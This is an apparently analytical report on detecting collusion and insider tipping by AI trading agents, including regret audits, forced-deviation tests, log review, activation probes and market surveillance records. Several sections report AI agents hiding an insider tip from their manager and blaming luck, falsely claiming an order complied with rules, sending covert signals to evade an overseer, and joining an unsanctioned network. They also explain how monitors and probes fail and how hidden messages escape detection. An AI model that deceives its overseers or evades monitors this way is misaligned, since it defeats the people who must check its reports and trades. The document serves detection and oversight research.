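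The digits make a good test because bidders who are simply competing have no reason to use them. Two bids with random endings would both end in 378 about one time in a million. Yet many retaliatory bids had no code, and those are harder to distinguish from real interest in a license. Cramton and Schwartz caution that the apparent signals may be coincidental. They counted six regular signalers among 153 bidders. On the two groups of licenses open to all bidders, the six paid $2.50 per resident covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. The individual licenses the six had signaled about were not noticeably cheaper, perhaps because bidders used signals where competition was strongest.

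The FCC and the Justice Department noticed the codes in the bidding itself. In November 1998, the government filed proposed settlements with three bidders (Department of Justice, *United States v. Omnipoint Corp*, 1998). It alleged that one of them, Mercury PCS, had used coded bids to agree with a competitor that they would stop bidding against each other. The FCC later made bidders choose from a short list of permitted increases, which left little room for codes.

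In the airline case, US airlines sent their fares to a database run by the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which distributed them to all the other airlines at least once a day. According to the Justice Department's 1992 complaint against eight airlines and the company, an airline would file a fare increase that was due to take effect two weeks later. If the others didn't file matching increases, the airline withdrew or postponed its own before any passenger paid it. Airlines could also attach the same footnote code to fares on two routes to show that a discount on one was a response to a discount on the other. Newspapers were describing the practice by 1990, and investigators could reconstruct the exchanges from the dated filings. The airlines settled without admitting wrongdoing and accepted restrictions on announcing fare increases in advance.

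A trading agent could use order sizes or quickly canceled orders in the same way. The spectrum bids were unusually easy to read because there were few of them and each named its bidder. A public stock feed contains millions of orders without names, and many innocent orders have odd sizes. The exchange can search for such codes more easily because it knows which broker sent each order. It would look for order sizes with the same ending that recur just before another agent changes its behavior.

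### Auditing one agent's record

A regret audit measures an agent's regret, which is the extra profit it could have made by following a different rule while everyone else's orders stayed the same. The audit needs no evidence about the other agent's intentions. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes that regulators require pricing algorithms to keep their regret low. The paper's test is for sellers, but it adapts easily to trading.

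Let uₜ(q) be what A would have earned in episode t by ordering q shares, and let qₜ be the order it placed. The simplest version compares A's record with the best single order size:

simple regret = max over q of Σ uₜ(q) − Σ uₜ(qₜ)

Hartline and colleagues use a stricter version, calibrated regret. It considers every rule r that replaces each order size with another, such as "whenever you bought 30,000, buy 40,000 instead":

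calibrated regret = max over r of Σ uₜ(r(qₜ)) − Σ uₜ(qₜ)

An algorithm meets the standard if its average regret per episode approaches zero as the number of recorded episodes grows. The table applies both versions to three takeovers with the usual numbers, which are a share priced at $40 but worth $52 and a price impact of 10 cents per 1,000 shares. Suppose A can order only 20,000, 30,000 or 40,000 shares.

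| Takeover | Others buy | A buys | A's profit | Profit from 20,000 | Profit from 30,000 | Profit from 40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30,000 | 30,000 | $180,000 | $140,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| Second | 30,000 | 30,000 | $180,000 | $140,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| Third | 80,000 | 20,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 | $30,000 | $0 |
| Total | | | $400,000 | $320,000 | $390,000 | $400,000 |

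A earned $400,000, and no single order size of the three, used every time, would have earned more, so its simple regret is zero. This doesn't reflect that A held back in the first two takeovers, because its good decision to buy less in the crowded third one offsets the loss. If A had ordered 40,000 whenever it ordered 30,000 and kept its 20,000 order the same, it would have earned $440,000, so its calibrated regret is $40,000, or about $13,300 per takeover.

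Tacit collusion fails this test because the regret calculation holds B's orders fixed. Buying only 30,000 shares makes sense for A if B would otherwise retaliate later, but it looks like a mistake when the calculation leaves out B's reaction.

The auditor has to know what untried orders would have earned. Hartline and colleagues propose that the algorithm sometimes choose at random and record the probability of each choice. If A randomly bought 40,000 shares in one takeover out of ten, the auditor could multiply the profit from those takeovers by ten to estimate what that order would have earned across all the takeovers. The original method required every possible choice to have some chance of being selected. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) drops that requirement and uses the highest regret compatible with the data. It also shows that simple regret is too weak a standard,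 because an opponent can manipulate an algorithm that meets only that standard into charging more than the competitive price.

An agent can still pass while trading too little. The auditor doesn't know a seller's true costs, so Hartline and colleagues count a record as innocent if any plausible costs would justify it. A seller can therefore pass by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. A trader can likewise pass by acting as if the share were worth less. Buying 30,000 shares while B bought 30,000 would have been A's best choice if A had believed the share was worth only $49. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to lower its prices.

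Passing the test also does not show where an agent got its information. Hartline and colleagues deliberately allow sellers to have correlated information, because sellers can know the same things without sharing them. For example, hotels in a business district all know that weekdays are busy. As a result, if one agent tips off another and both then trade skillfully, both pass.

The main false positives are agents that trade badly or have good reasons to trade less. A fund might forbid any holding above 30,000 shares, so the auditor should compare A's orders only with alternatives its owner allows. A lone insider who spreads purchases over a week could also fail the test if the auditor treats each day separately and ignores how buying today raises tomorrow's price. The auditor can avoid this by treating the whole week as one episode.

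The firm that runs the agent could do such an audit now, if it keeps the necessary records. A regulator would have to get those records from the firm. Language models don't normally output the probability of each order they might have placed, so the auditor would have to estimate these probabilities from repeated runs.

### Making an agent break ranks

An investigator with working copies of both agents can force A to buy 45,000 shares once instead of 30,000. If B punishes deviations, it should raise its next order from 30,000 to 40,000 and later go back to 30,000. If the agents are instead competing and each starts at 40,000, B would have reason to cut its order to 37,500 if it expected A to keep buying 45,000. If A then dropped to 30,000, a competing B should buy 45,000, because A has left it more of the profit.

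Random price movements mean the test needs more runs. In the earlier example of a price trigger, B reacted 84% of the time when A cheated and 2% of the time when A didn't, so a few runs would reveal the difference. With ten times as much noise, the rates were 54% and 42%, and the investigator would need about 270 runs with cheating and 270 without. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) averaged 1,000 simulations to deal with a similar problem in a market where demand kept changing. The program that undercut its competitor earned 81% of what it would otherwise have made when the test began in low demand, and 91% when it began in high demand.

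Researchers score the reaction in different ways. *Impact of Price Inflation on Algorithmic Collusion Through Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) treats the competitor cutting its own price within five steps as evidence of cooperation. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) measures how much an agent's choices change after a deviation. If B buys 40,000 shares with probability 0.9 after A cheats and 0.1 after A holds back, the difference is 0.8. A developer can subtract a penalty based on this number from the agent's reward during training to discourage retaliation.

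### Genuine and spurious collusion

Researchers disagree about whether a reaction followed by a return to high prices is punishment or only resembles it. Collusion is genuine if the programs' strategies make undercutting unprofitable, and spurious if undercutting would be profitable but the programs haven't discovered this. Calvano and co-authors classify their pricing programs' collusion as genuine, partly because of how the programs react to a forced price cut.

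Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of pricing programs, switched off learning, and then forced one program in each pair to change its price. After a forced price cut, the other program cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and 1,006 pairs then returned to their earlier behavior. But after a forced price increase, the other program still cut its price in 960 pairs. A rule for deterring undercutting would not need to respond to a price increase this way.

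The return to high prices was also weaker evidence than it looked. In 914 pairs, the two programs ended up in the same pattern from every possible starting point, so they would have returned after any disturbance. Even pairs of programs with random strategies returned 70% of the time.

The researchers then calculated whether cheating would have been profitable. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which agrees with Calvano and co-authors. But the best possible plan against the same opponent, which allowed repeated deviations, raised an agent's profit by 17.5% on average. The programs had never tried this plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call the deterrence incomplete because it works against naive price cuts but not well-planned ones.

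A single price cut can also be unprofitable when there is no collusion. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), about 41% of forced deviations were unprofitable early in training, when prices were still close to the competitive level, and about 36% were unprofitable later, after some programs had learned to keep prices high. An investigator should therefore compare the result with what competing agents would produce.

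Removing the programs' memory is a more direct test for punishment, since a program that can't remember what others did can't retaliate. If newly trained copies without memory still earn high profits, punishment isn't necessary for those profits. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite work by Hansen and co-authors in which programs with no ability to punish still reached high prices. They also cite Asker and co-authors, who studied programs that ignored future profits. Prices fell to the competitive level once those programs could also learn what their untried choices would have earned. The same information would have corrected A's mistaken $140,000 estimate for the larger order. The memory test works less well for language models, because deleting an agent's notes doesn't remove what the model learned about price wars from its training text.

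Pairing an agent with a new opponent tests whether its restraint depends on its old partner. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso measured prices on a scale from 0 for competition to 1 for monopoly. The original pairs averaged 0.67, but programs matched with programs from other training runs averaged 0.13. A firm that can test its agent only against substitutes may therefore miss coordination, because the agent may compete with a substitute and still hold back against its usual partner. Changing the pairs is not a lasting remedy, because programs that keep learning can partly restore high prices with a new partner.

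These results concern one simple kind of program in one market with visible prices, so they don't show that trading agents never punish one another. They do weaken the case for the price trigger that Dou and colleagues described. Hao Yang, discussing that work, noted that the programs react to shocks much as economic theory predicts, but asked whether they have truly "learned" the principles behind that behavior. The price trigger did grow stronger when the programs gave more weight to future profits, as real deterrence should. Forcing those programs to trade *less* than usual, and matching them with programs they didn't train with, would help settle the question.

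Deviation tests can also produce false positives in trading, because B may see the price rise after A's large order, infer good news and buy more. The investigator can prevent this by telling B the share's true value in advance. Today, a developer that trained both agents could run the full set of tests, but a regulator would need working copies of the agents from both firms.

### Which versions of the takeover each test would flag

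Every test in the table requires many takeovers like the one at $52. The last column covers both forcing A to deviate and replacing A with a new opponent.

| What happened between A and B | Screen on public data | Regret audit | Intervention on the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck, or the same public data | No | No, if both trade well | No |
| Same model | Only if the model's habits distort prices across the market | Only if the model trades badly | No |
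| A tipped B | Only if A sent the tip through its orders | No | Yes, if replacing A changes which companies B buys |
| Each holds back because the other would retaliate | No | Yes | Yes, if the original pair is available |
| Both wrongly learned to buy too little | No | Yes | No, because B doesn't react to A |

The regret audit flags both kinds of restraint but can't distinguish them, so an investigator would follow a failed audit with a forced deviation.

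A tip is the hardest form of sharing to catch because agent B can trade on the stolen news exactly as an honest competitor would trade on good research. The investigator can only tell that B depended on agent A by replacing A and seeing whether B's trades change. If the investigator can't run both agents, the remaining option is to look for the message between them.

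## Messages, logs and stated reasons as evidence

If agent A wrote "the board approves $52 on Thursday" at 10:02 and agent B bought shares at 10:05, an investigator would learn more from that message than from years of price data. Market data show what the agents did, and the agents' internal records can also show what each one knew, where it got the information and what reason it gave for trading. But the agents write many of these records themselves, so an investigator has to decide how far to believe each record.

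### Five kinds of record

In their November 2026 survey of trading agents, Ren and colleagues rank evidence much as an auditor would, by who produced a record, whether anyone has tested it, and who could have changed it. The table applies their ranking to B's purchase, from weakest evidence to strongest.

| Evidence | What it might show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own account | B bought because the shares looked cheap | It may be false |
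| The firm's internal logs | B opened A's message at 10:03 | The firm, or B itself, may be able to change them |
| Replay on the same inputs | B rarely buys when the message is removed | It requires the original inputs, memory and model version |
| Inspection of the model | B's internal activity changed when it read the message | It requires access to the model's internals and is hard to interpret |
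| Outside records | B's broker filled the order at 10:05 | They rarely show why B traded |

The ranking orders records by independence, not by relevance. A broker's statement is hard to fake but won't show a tip. A message log ranks second from the bottom, yet it may be the only record that contains the tip. The ideal evidence would be a message log held by someone outside both firms, such as the operator of the forum where A and B posted.

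Outside records are still good for catching errors. In the survey's hypothetical NVIDIA trade, the agent's books list 3,000 shares but the broker's statement lists 2,800, because the broker filled only part of the second order.

Ren and colleagues also ask whether a reviewer could reconstruct a single decision from records alone. The reviewer would need the dated inputs, the agent's reasoning, the intent or authorization behind the order, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. None of the studies they surveyed recorded all five, and the closest recorded three. Several studies captured messages between agents, but almost always within one firm's system or a simulated market. None recorded coordination between firms in a live market, which is the evidence an investigator of A and B would need. Firms may keep more records than researchers do, partly because record-keeping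 rules require it, so the gaps in these studies are weak evidence of what an investigator could obtain.

Even complete records can be hard to interpret. In a test cited in the survey, the best method for analysing failed runs by teams of agents identified the agent responsible 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2%. If B is really a team of an analyst, a trader and a risk manager, an investigator may identify which one caused the purchase without finding the message that prompted it.

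Replay can help answer that question, but it takes many runs. In one experiment that Ren and colleagues describe, a researcher reran financial agents more than 4,700 times on identical inputs. Small models nearly always repeated their decisions but were right only 20 to 42% of the time. The most capable models repeated theirs 50 to 96% of the time. If B bought in 70% of reruns with A's message and 50% without it, an investigator would need about 93 runs of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

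### The reasons agents give

The best-known evidence that a trading agent may misreport its reasons is a 2023 experiment that Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described in *Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure*. GPT-4 managed a portfolio for a fictional firm and was under pressure to perform when it received leaked news of a takeover. In most runs it bought shares because of the tip, and it generally kept this from its manager, according to Ren and colleagues. The firmest warning against illegal trading made such purchases very rare but didn't eliminate them.

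*When Agents Collude* (2026) reuses the scenario and prints a run with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. In its private reasoning, the model recommended buying before the news broke and leaving the tip out of its report to keep "plausible deniability". In the report, it credited further market analysis, and when the manager asked about advance knowledge, it called the result luck. An investigator with both the reasoning and the report could see that they conflicted. But one transcript doesn't show how often this happens, and a small model is a poor guide to the most capable ones.

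*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) recreates the scenario in new wording and varies what the agent stands to gain and what its manager knows. Varying these conditions could help explain a false report. An agent that gives a false reason only to a manager who doesn't know about the tip is exploiting the manager's ignorance. If it gives the same reason to a manager who already knows, it may just be producing a standard explanation for a trade.

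Manabat cites a 2025 Anthropic study in which AI systems shared sensitive information with competitors, which is similar to A tipping B. In Alpha Arena, a contest in which six leading models traded cryptocurrency derivatives with real money, every order came with a written justification. Ren and colleagues report that in one test a model's visible reasoning differed from its internal reasoning.

For the models in use at the end of 2026, the most relevant evidence concerns trading rules rather than tips. *ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave models $100,000 each in a simulated market and let them make 30 trading decisions per session. Software checked every order against rules such as a limit on daily price moves, and recorded the model's explanation separately. In one session, an older model noted that a share had risen 15.4%, past the 10% limit. It still tried to sell 900 shares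 and wrote that the order complied with every rule, but the software blocked the order.

The software rejected 8.9% of orders from GPT-6 Astra, 11.5% from Claude Fable and 18.9% from Kimi K3. Astra's figure is somewhat low because it placed no orders in about 42% of sessions, and these counted as having no rejections. A rejected order doesn't prove bad faith, since some checks used figures that the models couldn't see. Telling the models to make a profit while avoiding detection had no consistent effect on how many orders the software rejected. These results show that an agent's statement that it followed the rules is no substitute for checking the order, though they don't measure how often the same models would trade on a tip.

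### Sellers who can message each other

An agent's messages are usually better evidence than its explanations, because it writes them to influence another agent rather than to satisfy a reviewer. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when sellers can communicate. Five sellers and five buyers, all running on GPT-4.1 in this test, traded metal in lots for 30 rounds through a simplified order book. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. In ten sessions, each seller could send the other sellers one message per round, and in another ten, the sellers couldn't communicate. The instructions didn't suggest using the messages to coordinate.

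When the sellers could message each other, their private plans contained more signs of coordination, and their asking prices stayed above $90 and became more alike. A second model scored the plans without seeing the messages, so the signs were visible in the reasoning alone. But messaging did not clearly raise trade prices or profits. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while average total profit was about $451 with messages and $613 without. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for both measures. An investigator who looked only for high profits would have missed these sellers, and one who read their messages would have found an attempt to coordinate but no proof that it worked.

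In further sessions, the researchers told the sellers that an overseer was reading their messages. If the overseer, also a language model, found clear collusion, the sellers could send at most five characters at a time for the rest of the session. Some still sent single symbols, such as a downward arrow that might have meant a price cut. The average trade price still fell to $86.24, so oversight seems to have helped, though it didn't end the attempts.

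The sellers' chief executive had a much larger effect by threatening to decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins. The average price rose to about $96, with or without the overseer. The threat gave each seller its own reason to charge more, so the increase isn't clear evidence of collusion. Five firms that each tell their agents to protect margins could produce high prices without any contact, so an investigator should read an agent's instructions alongside its messages.

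### When the reasoning matches the behavior

Some proposals for catching collusion rely on a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. If a colluding agent writes misleading reasoning, a mismatch between that reasoning and its behavior could expose it. Lee and Park (2026), in *Faithful yet Collusive*, tested this idea on nine models that set prices for competing goods over 300 rounds. They measured collusion using the same profit gain metric as Calvano and co-authors, where 1 means monopoly profits.

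Lee and Park compared agents' words with their behavior in two ways. First, they had another model list the causes each agent mentioned, such as a competitor's price affecting its own profit. They then used statistical tests to check whether the same links appeared in the record of prices, sales and profits, and gave each agent a score, with 1 for a perfect match. Second, they compared how often an agent wrote in cooperative or competitive terms with how often it priced that way.

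Claude Sonnet 4.5 colluded most when there were two sellers, with a profit gain of 0.98. It wrote openly about cooperating, and its prices closely matched those statements, but it scored only 0.68 on its accounts of cause and effect. GPT-5 had the best score on these accounts, 0.94, and still had a profit gain of 0.56. A monitor that looked for false accounts of cause and effect would have treated GPT-5 as a low priority.

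Searching for incriminating phrases could miss a case like Mistral 7B, which had a modest profit gain of 0.18 but no cooperative language in its reasoning.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that monitoring reasoning "cannot detect collusion", is stronger than its results support. Lee and Park acknowledge that reading Sonnet's reasoning would have revealed the coordination, and they didn't run a monitor and count how many cases it caught. Their second comparison is also crude. It treats a price as cooperative only if it is higher than the competitor's last price, so two sellers that both hold the monopoly price count as neutral. The paper's more modest conclusion, that reading the reasoning can't be the only safeguard, is well supported. An investigator should read an agent's reasoning and treat an admission as a strong lead, but shouldn't clear the agent because its reasoning is consistent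 and sounds innocent.

### Using a model to review the records

Firms may produce far more of these records than people can read, so some will want language models to review them. Luo and colleagues tested the same four models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as monitors. Each model saw a marked order or trade with a few neighboring records and had to decide whether it involved one of five kinds of market manipulation. Half of the 900 marked records did. The test didn't include insider tips.

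The score, called F1, combines the share of suspicious records that a monitor catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Claude Fable scored 83.5% when the account names hinted at the accounts' roles, but 70.0% when the researchers replaced them with neutral names. The other three models also lost between 8 and 18 points. Real accounts don't have such revealing names, so the lower scores are more realistic. A simple statistical classifier did better, at 89.2%, though it had learned from 900 labeled examples and the language models had none.

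With neutral names, Kimi K3 flagged about 92% of the suspicious records, but about 40% of its flags were wrong, even though half the records in the sample were suspicious. In a real market, where few records are suspicious, nearly all such flags would be false positives.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a trader's explanation could mislead a monitor. They showed each model 128 orders that the software had rejected and asked whether the orders were acceptable. Claude Fable wrongly approved 8 when it saw the rules, the account and the order. It approved 19 when it also saw the trader's reasoning and claim of compliance. With an added instruction to check the order independently, it approved 2. The explanation had no clear effect on the other three models. A firm that automates its reviews should probably have the monitor judge the order before it sees the trader's explanation.

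### Monitors that read a model's internal states

As a language model writes, it produces internal numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to detect something from these numbers, such as whether the model is lying. Researchers often score a probe by how often it ranks a random guilty agent above a random innocent one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. In earlier tests, probes for secret collusion scored close to 1.

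In *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, Mohsin and Rahman (2026) argue that those scores mostly measured something else. In their main experiment, groups of three to eight agents discussed a decision for four rounds and then voted between two options. In some groups, one or more agents had private instructions to covertly steer the others towards the worse option. Mohsin and Rahman identified three pitfalls in testing monitors on groups like these.

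**The test data may include the result.** Some earlier tests scored each discussion after the vote. In those tests, a rule that only checked whether anyone had voted for the colluders' option scored 0.99 without using data from inside a model, but it caught nothing when applied before the vote. A trading monitor could look just as impressive if researchers tested it on records that already included B's well-timed purchase.

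**A probe may detect the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself.** In earlier tests, all of the colluders and none of the innocent agents had been instructed to collude. Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the instruction and refused it. A probe built to a published design scored 0.46 at telling colluders from these refusers, which is no better than chance. They then trained a better probe, with refusers among its innocent examples, which scored 1.00 but fell to 0.61 when they removed the instruction from the text the model processed. Unfamiliar inputs may explain part of that drop, but most of the probe's success seems to have come from detecting the instruction.

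A probe on B might likewise show only that B had read the tip. That would matter in the European Union if courts accept Poelzig and Dittrich's view that a user possesses any information the agent has processed. But a log of B's inputs would be a simpler way to show that B had read the tip, and neither the log nor the probe would prove that the tip caused the purchase.

**The comparison may be unfair to monitors that read text.** Before the vote, the better probe caught 86% of attempts at a threshold that flagged 1% of innocent groups. A monitor given the option each agent had publicly argued for caught only 5%. But in 57% of the attempts, no colluder had yet publicly argued for the target option, so there was little evidence in the text to detect. The probe did better largely because the instruction had left traces in the activations.

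Probes can still detect something beyond the instruction. When Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction and let each decide whether to collude, a probe trained on those choices scored 0.73 at separating colluders from refusers, even with the instruction removed. The best version of this probe caught 45% of attempts while flagging 1% of innocent groups. In another test, they trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights, so that no instruction mentioned it. One probe scored 0.995 at separating those agents from others, though it may have been detecting traces of the colluders' messages used in that training.

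None of these tests involved trading. The agents voted in committees or reviewed computer code, and the researchers deliberately induced the collusion. One version of the alarm caught 87% of attempts, but only 55% when the researchers told all the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it.

Access is probably the bigger obstacle. A probe needs the activations of each agent it monitors. A broker or regulator doesn't have these, but the company that hosts the model might.

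### What reading messages can and cannot show

Agents sometimes communicate in ways that anyone with the right records can see. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board during a cybersecurity test, and that about 700 had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents' posts were evidence of contact, and the investigation also covered their reasoning. An investigator of A and B might have to obtain those records from two unrelated firms.

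Collusion can be much harder to detect from agents' messages. In Mohsin and Rahman's committees, a classifier that read only the agents' public messages caught 20% of collusion attempts before the vote, while flagging 1% of innocent groups. Two language models acting as judges caught 10% and 25%. Many of the attempts that left no public sign failed, but a failed attempt to share inside information could still interest a regulator.

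Language models can also hide a message inside text that looks ordinary. Statistics then limits what any monitor can achieve by reading alone. Let *d* be the largest difference between the probability that a suspect message has some feature and the probability that an ordinary message has it, over every feature a test could use. For any test that looks at one message,

share of suspect messages caught ≤ share of ordinary messages flagged + *d*

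If suspect messages have exactly the same statistics as ordinary ones, *d* is zero and no test can do better than chance. A test that caught 90% of the hidden tips would also flag 90% of the innocent messages.

Suppose the only difference is that a certain phrase appears in 30% of suspect messages and 20% of ordinary ones, so *d* is 0.1. A test that flags 1% of ordinary messages can then catch at most 11% of suspect ones. If A keeps writing, the evidence accumulates, and with about 230 independent messages an investigator could catch A 90% of the time while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent agents. If the phrase appeared in 21% of suspect messages instead of 30%, the investigator would need about 21,000 messages for the same accuracy. Reading messages is therefore more promising against agents that exchange secrets every day than against a single tip about a takeover.

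The investigator has to know what ordinary messages look like. A vendor's update to the model could change how often a given phrase appears, and a test based on old messages would then flag innocent agents.

Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies this reasoning to agents that belong to different principals. Since no firm can look inside another's models, a monitor has to rely on messages, timing and tool use, and it may not see all of those. Ghanem proposes combining these signals, so that agents would have to make all of them look normal at once. Agents can still evade detection by sending less information, and a takeover tip would need only a company's name and the word "buy".

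An investigator can test whether A's harmless-looking message influenced B, without decoding it, by rerunning B with the message removed. If B then buys far less often, it may still have been responding to the public analysis in the message rather than to a hidden signal. To check, the investigator could replace the message with a rewording that has the same plain meaning. If B then stops buying, something other than the plain meaning probably mattered. If B still buys, the message could still have contained a hidden signal, because such signals survived rewording in research that Ghanem cites.

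## What present surveillance sees and how much it catches

An investigator can rerun agent B only after something has drawn attention to it. The first sign usually has to come from the trading records that brokers and exchanges already send to regulators. These records describe orders in great detail but contain little about the software that placed them.

### What US regulators can look up

The consolidated audit trail replaced separate older records. For decades brokers answered regulators' questions about trades on blue paper forms, and people still call the electronic version "blue sheets". A 1996 SEC settlement with the Nasdaq dealers' association over the odd-eighths affair required a time-ordered record of orders in Nasdaq stocks. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build one record for the whole market, and they reported finishing it in July 2024, according to the SEC's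 *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

The audit trail covers US shares and listed options, but not futures or prediction-market contracts. For each order, it records when a broker received or created the order, which brokers and exchanges handled it, and any change, cancellation or trade, and it links these events into a single history. It took in 154 trillion events in 2024, up from 109 trillion in 2022. Authorized staff at the SEC, FINRA and the exchanges can search it, and FINRA runs searches for many exchanges under contract. Each customer has a code, so staff can follow one customer across several brokers, although a foreign customer may have more than one code.

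The system no longer links the code to a name. The SEC stopped requiring Social Security numbers in 2020 and the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals in February 2025. In January 2026 it extended the change to foreign individuals, companies and authorized traders, and let the exchanges delete the customer details they already held. An investigator who wants a name must now ask the broker, usually through the blue sheets. These cover only completed trades, but they include the customer's name, taxpayer number, employer and account opening date.

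Other cuts were made to save money. When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, partly because the exchanges may now delete all data older than three years, and options market makers' quotes after six months. The audit trail alone is therefore not enough to search for people with a long record of well-timed trades, as the SEC has done with 15 years of data. In December 2025 the exchanges also asked for views on dropping the customer codes, without which an agent that trades through five brokers would look like five customers. The New York Stock Exchange had told the SEC earlier that year that it needed the codes.

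In November 2026 the SEC formally proposed to take over the audit trail from the exchanges and FINRA and to pay for it with money from Congress. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that brokers and exchanges would send substantially the same data as now, and that comments are due by January 25, 2027. Most firms would have to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time. Two such clocks can differ by up to 100 milliseconds, so the records couldn't show which of two firms' orders came first if the orders were less than 100 milliseconds apart. This matters little for language model agents that take seconds to decide, but it could hide which of two faster programs followed the other.

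The most important gap here, which the proposal doesn't fill either, is that brokers don't have to report which model chose a trade, what it had read or which other agents it had contacted. The terms they must report for each order include the security, price, size, direction, order type and any special handling instructions. Consolidated Audit Trail, LLC's *CAT Reporting Technical Specifications for Industry Members* (2026) also lists fields for the account, the type of account holder and any information barrier around the desk handling the order. The specifications define a "trading algorithm", so the data may show that an order passed through one, but the algorithm that splits up an order at a broker is often not the agent that decided to trade.

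Regulators are also adding AI to their own surveillance. Michael Selig, chair of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, has said that the agency is building AI to police markets (Law360, *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*). Davis (2026), in *Regulators deploy AI tools for market supervision*, reports that agencies are using AI to monitor exposures and communications. Better software can find unusual patterns in order data sooner, but it can't recover messages that nobody collected.

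### Algorithm codes and suspicion reports in Europe

European surveillance relies more on reports from firms. Under the Market Abuse Regulation, brokers and exchanges must monitor for insider dealing and manipulation. When they have reasonable grounds for suspicion, they must send the regulator a suspicious transaction and order report without delay. The United Kingdom kept this system after leaving the EU. A report can cover an order that never traded, and its writer can explain why the activity looked suspicious. But a broker sees only its own customers, so if A and B use different brokers, each broker may see one ordinary purchase.

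EU trade reports partly identify the software behind a trade. When an algorithm within an investment firm makes the investment decision, the firm must report a code for that algorithm, and another code if an algorithm carried out the trade. An investigator can therefore separate agent B's trades from those of a human colleague at the same fund. But each firm chooses its own codes, so two funds that run the same language model will report different ones, and the codes don't show whether a shared model explains their matching trades. A private customer's agent may have no code, because the duty to report falls on the firm.

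The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) also publishes a market cleanliness measure, the percentage of takeover announcements that follow an abnormal share price move in the direction of the news. The measure is useful for watching a whole market over several years, but it doesn't identify anyone. Like any event study, it can't distinguish a leak from good research or press speculation. It could rise if thousands of agents start trading on the same merger rumor, and it could miss insiders who buy slowly enough not to move the price.

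### Public wallets with hidden owners

On Polymarket, the best-known prediction market that settles on a public blockchain, anyone can download the completed trades of every account, or wallet, but outsiders can't download a list of who owns the wallets. Trades in US stocks are confidential, but a regulator can get the owner's name from a broker.

Public data let researchers search for insiders without official access. In *From Iran to Taylor Swift* (2026), Joshua Mitts and Moran Ofir scored wallets' positions in individual Polymarket markets using five signals, including bet size, timing and profit. Their screen flagged more than 210,000 wallet-market pairs. The flagged traders won about 70% of the time and made roughly $143 million. Luck alone can't explain that many wins, but the high win rate is partly a result of using profit as a signal. The screen also can't distinguish trading on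 inside information from skilled forecasting, and one person may own many of the wallets.

The cases of 2026 depended on identifying people, because each bet was suspicious only in light of the bettor's job, which blockchains don't record. In February, Kalshi, a US prediction exchange that checks its customers' identities, announced that it had fined and suspended an editor employed by the YouTube star MrBeast for betting on the contents of MrBeast's videos. The same month, Israeli prosecutors charged a military reservist and a civilian over Polymarket bets that allegedly used classified information. In April, US prosecutors accused a soldier of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting on the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, with secret knowledge of the operation.

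Software already trades on these markets. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo et al., 2025) estimated that traders had made about $40 million in a year from inconsistent prices on Polymarket. The busiest accounts made thousands of such trades, which strongly suggests automation. A wallet that trades at all hours probably belongs to a program, but its trades don't show whether the program is a fixed script or a language model. An agent can also open a new wallet for each bet at almost no cost, so any test that needs a long record from one account will fail.

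The table compares the main records. None of them covers what an agent read or whom it contacted.

| Record | Orders that never traded | Owner's name | Software that chose the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consolidated audit trail | Yes | No, only a customer code | Not among the required terms |
| US blue sheets | No | Yes | No |
| EU trade reports | No | Yes, or a company identifier | The firm's own code for its algorithm |
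| Blockchain record of a prediction market | Usually not | No | No |

### One alert, from flag to case

Suppose B buys shares in the target at $40 on a Monday, and the companies announce the $52 bid on Thursday morning. B's broker must report the order by 8 a.m. on Tuesday. Regulators can see the raw data starting at 8 a.m. on Wednesday, and the corrected, linked version by 8 a.m. the following Tuesday. A record of B's purchase is available before the bid becomes public, but nobody has a reason to look at it.

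Thursday's price jump gives FINRA a reason to review earlier trades. FINRA routinely reviews trading ahead of major corporate news, looking for accounts whose purchases were unusually large, well timed or out of character. Agents make this first step harder because they add innocent buyers. If many retail agents read the same feed, hundreds of accounts may have bought on the same days as B. It is also harder to tell whether a purchase is out of character for an agent that trades hundreds of stocks a week.

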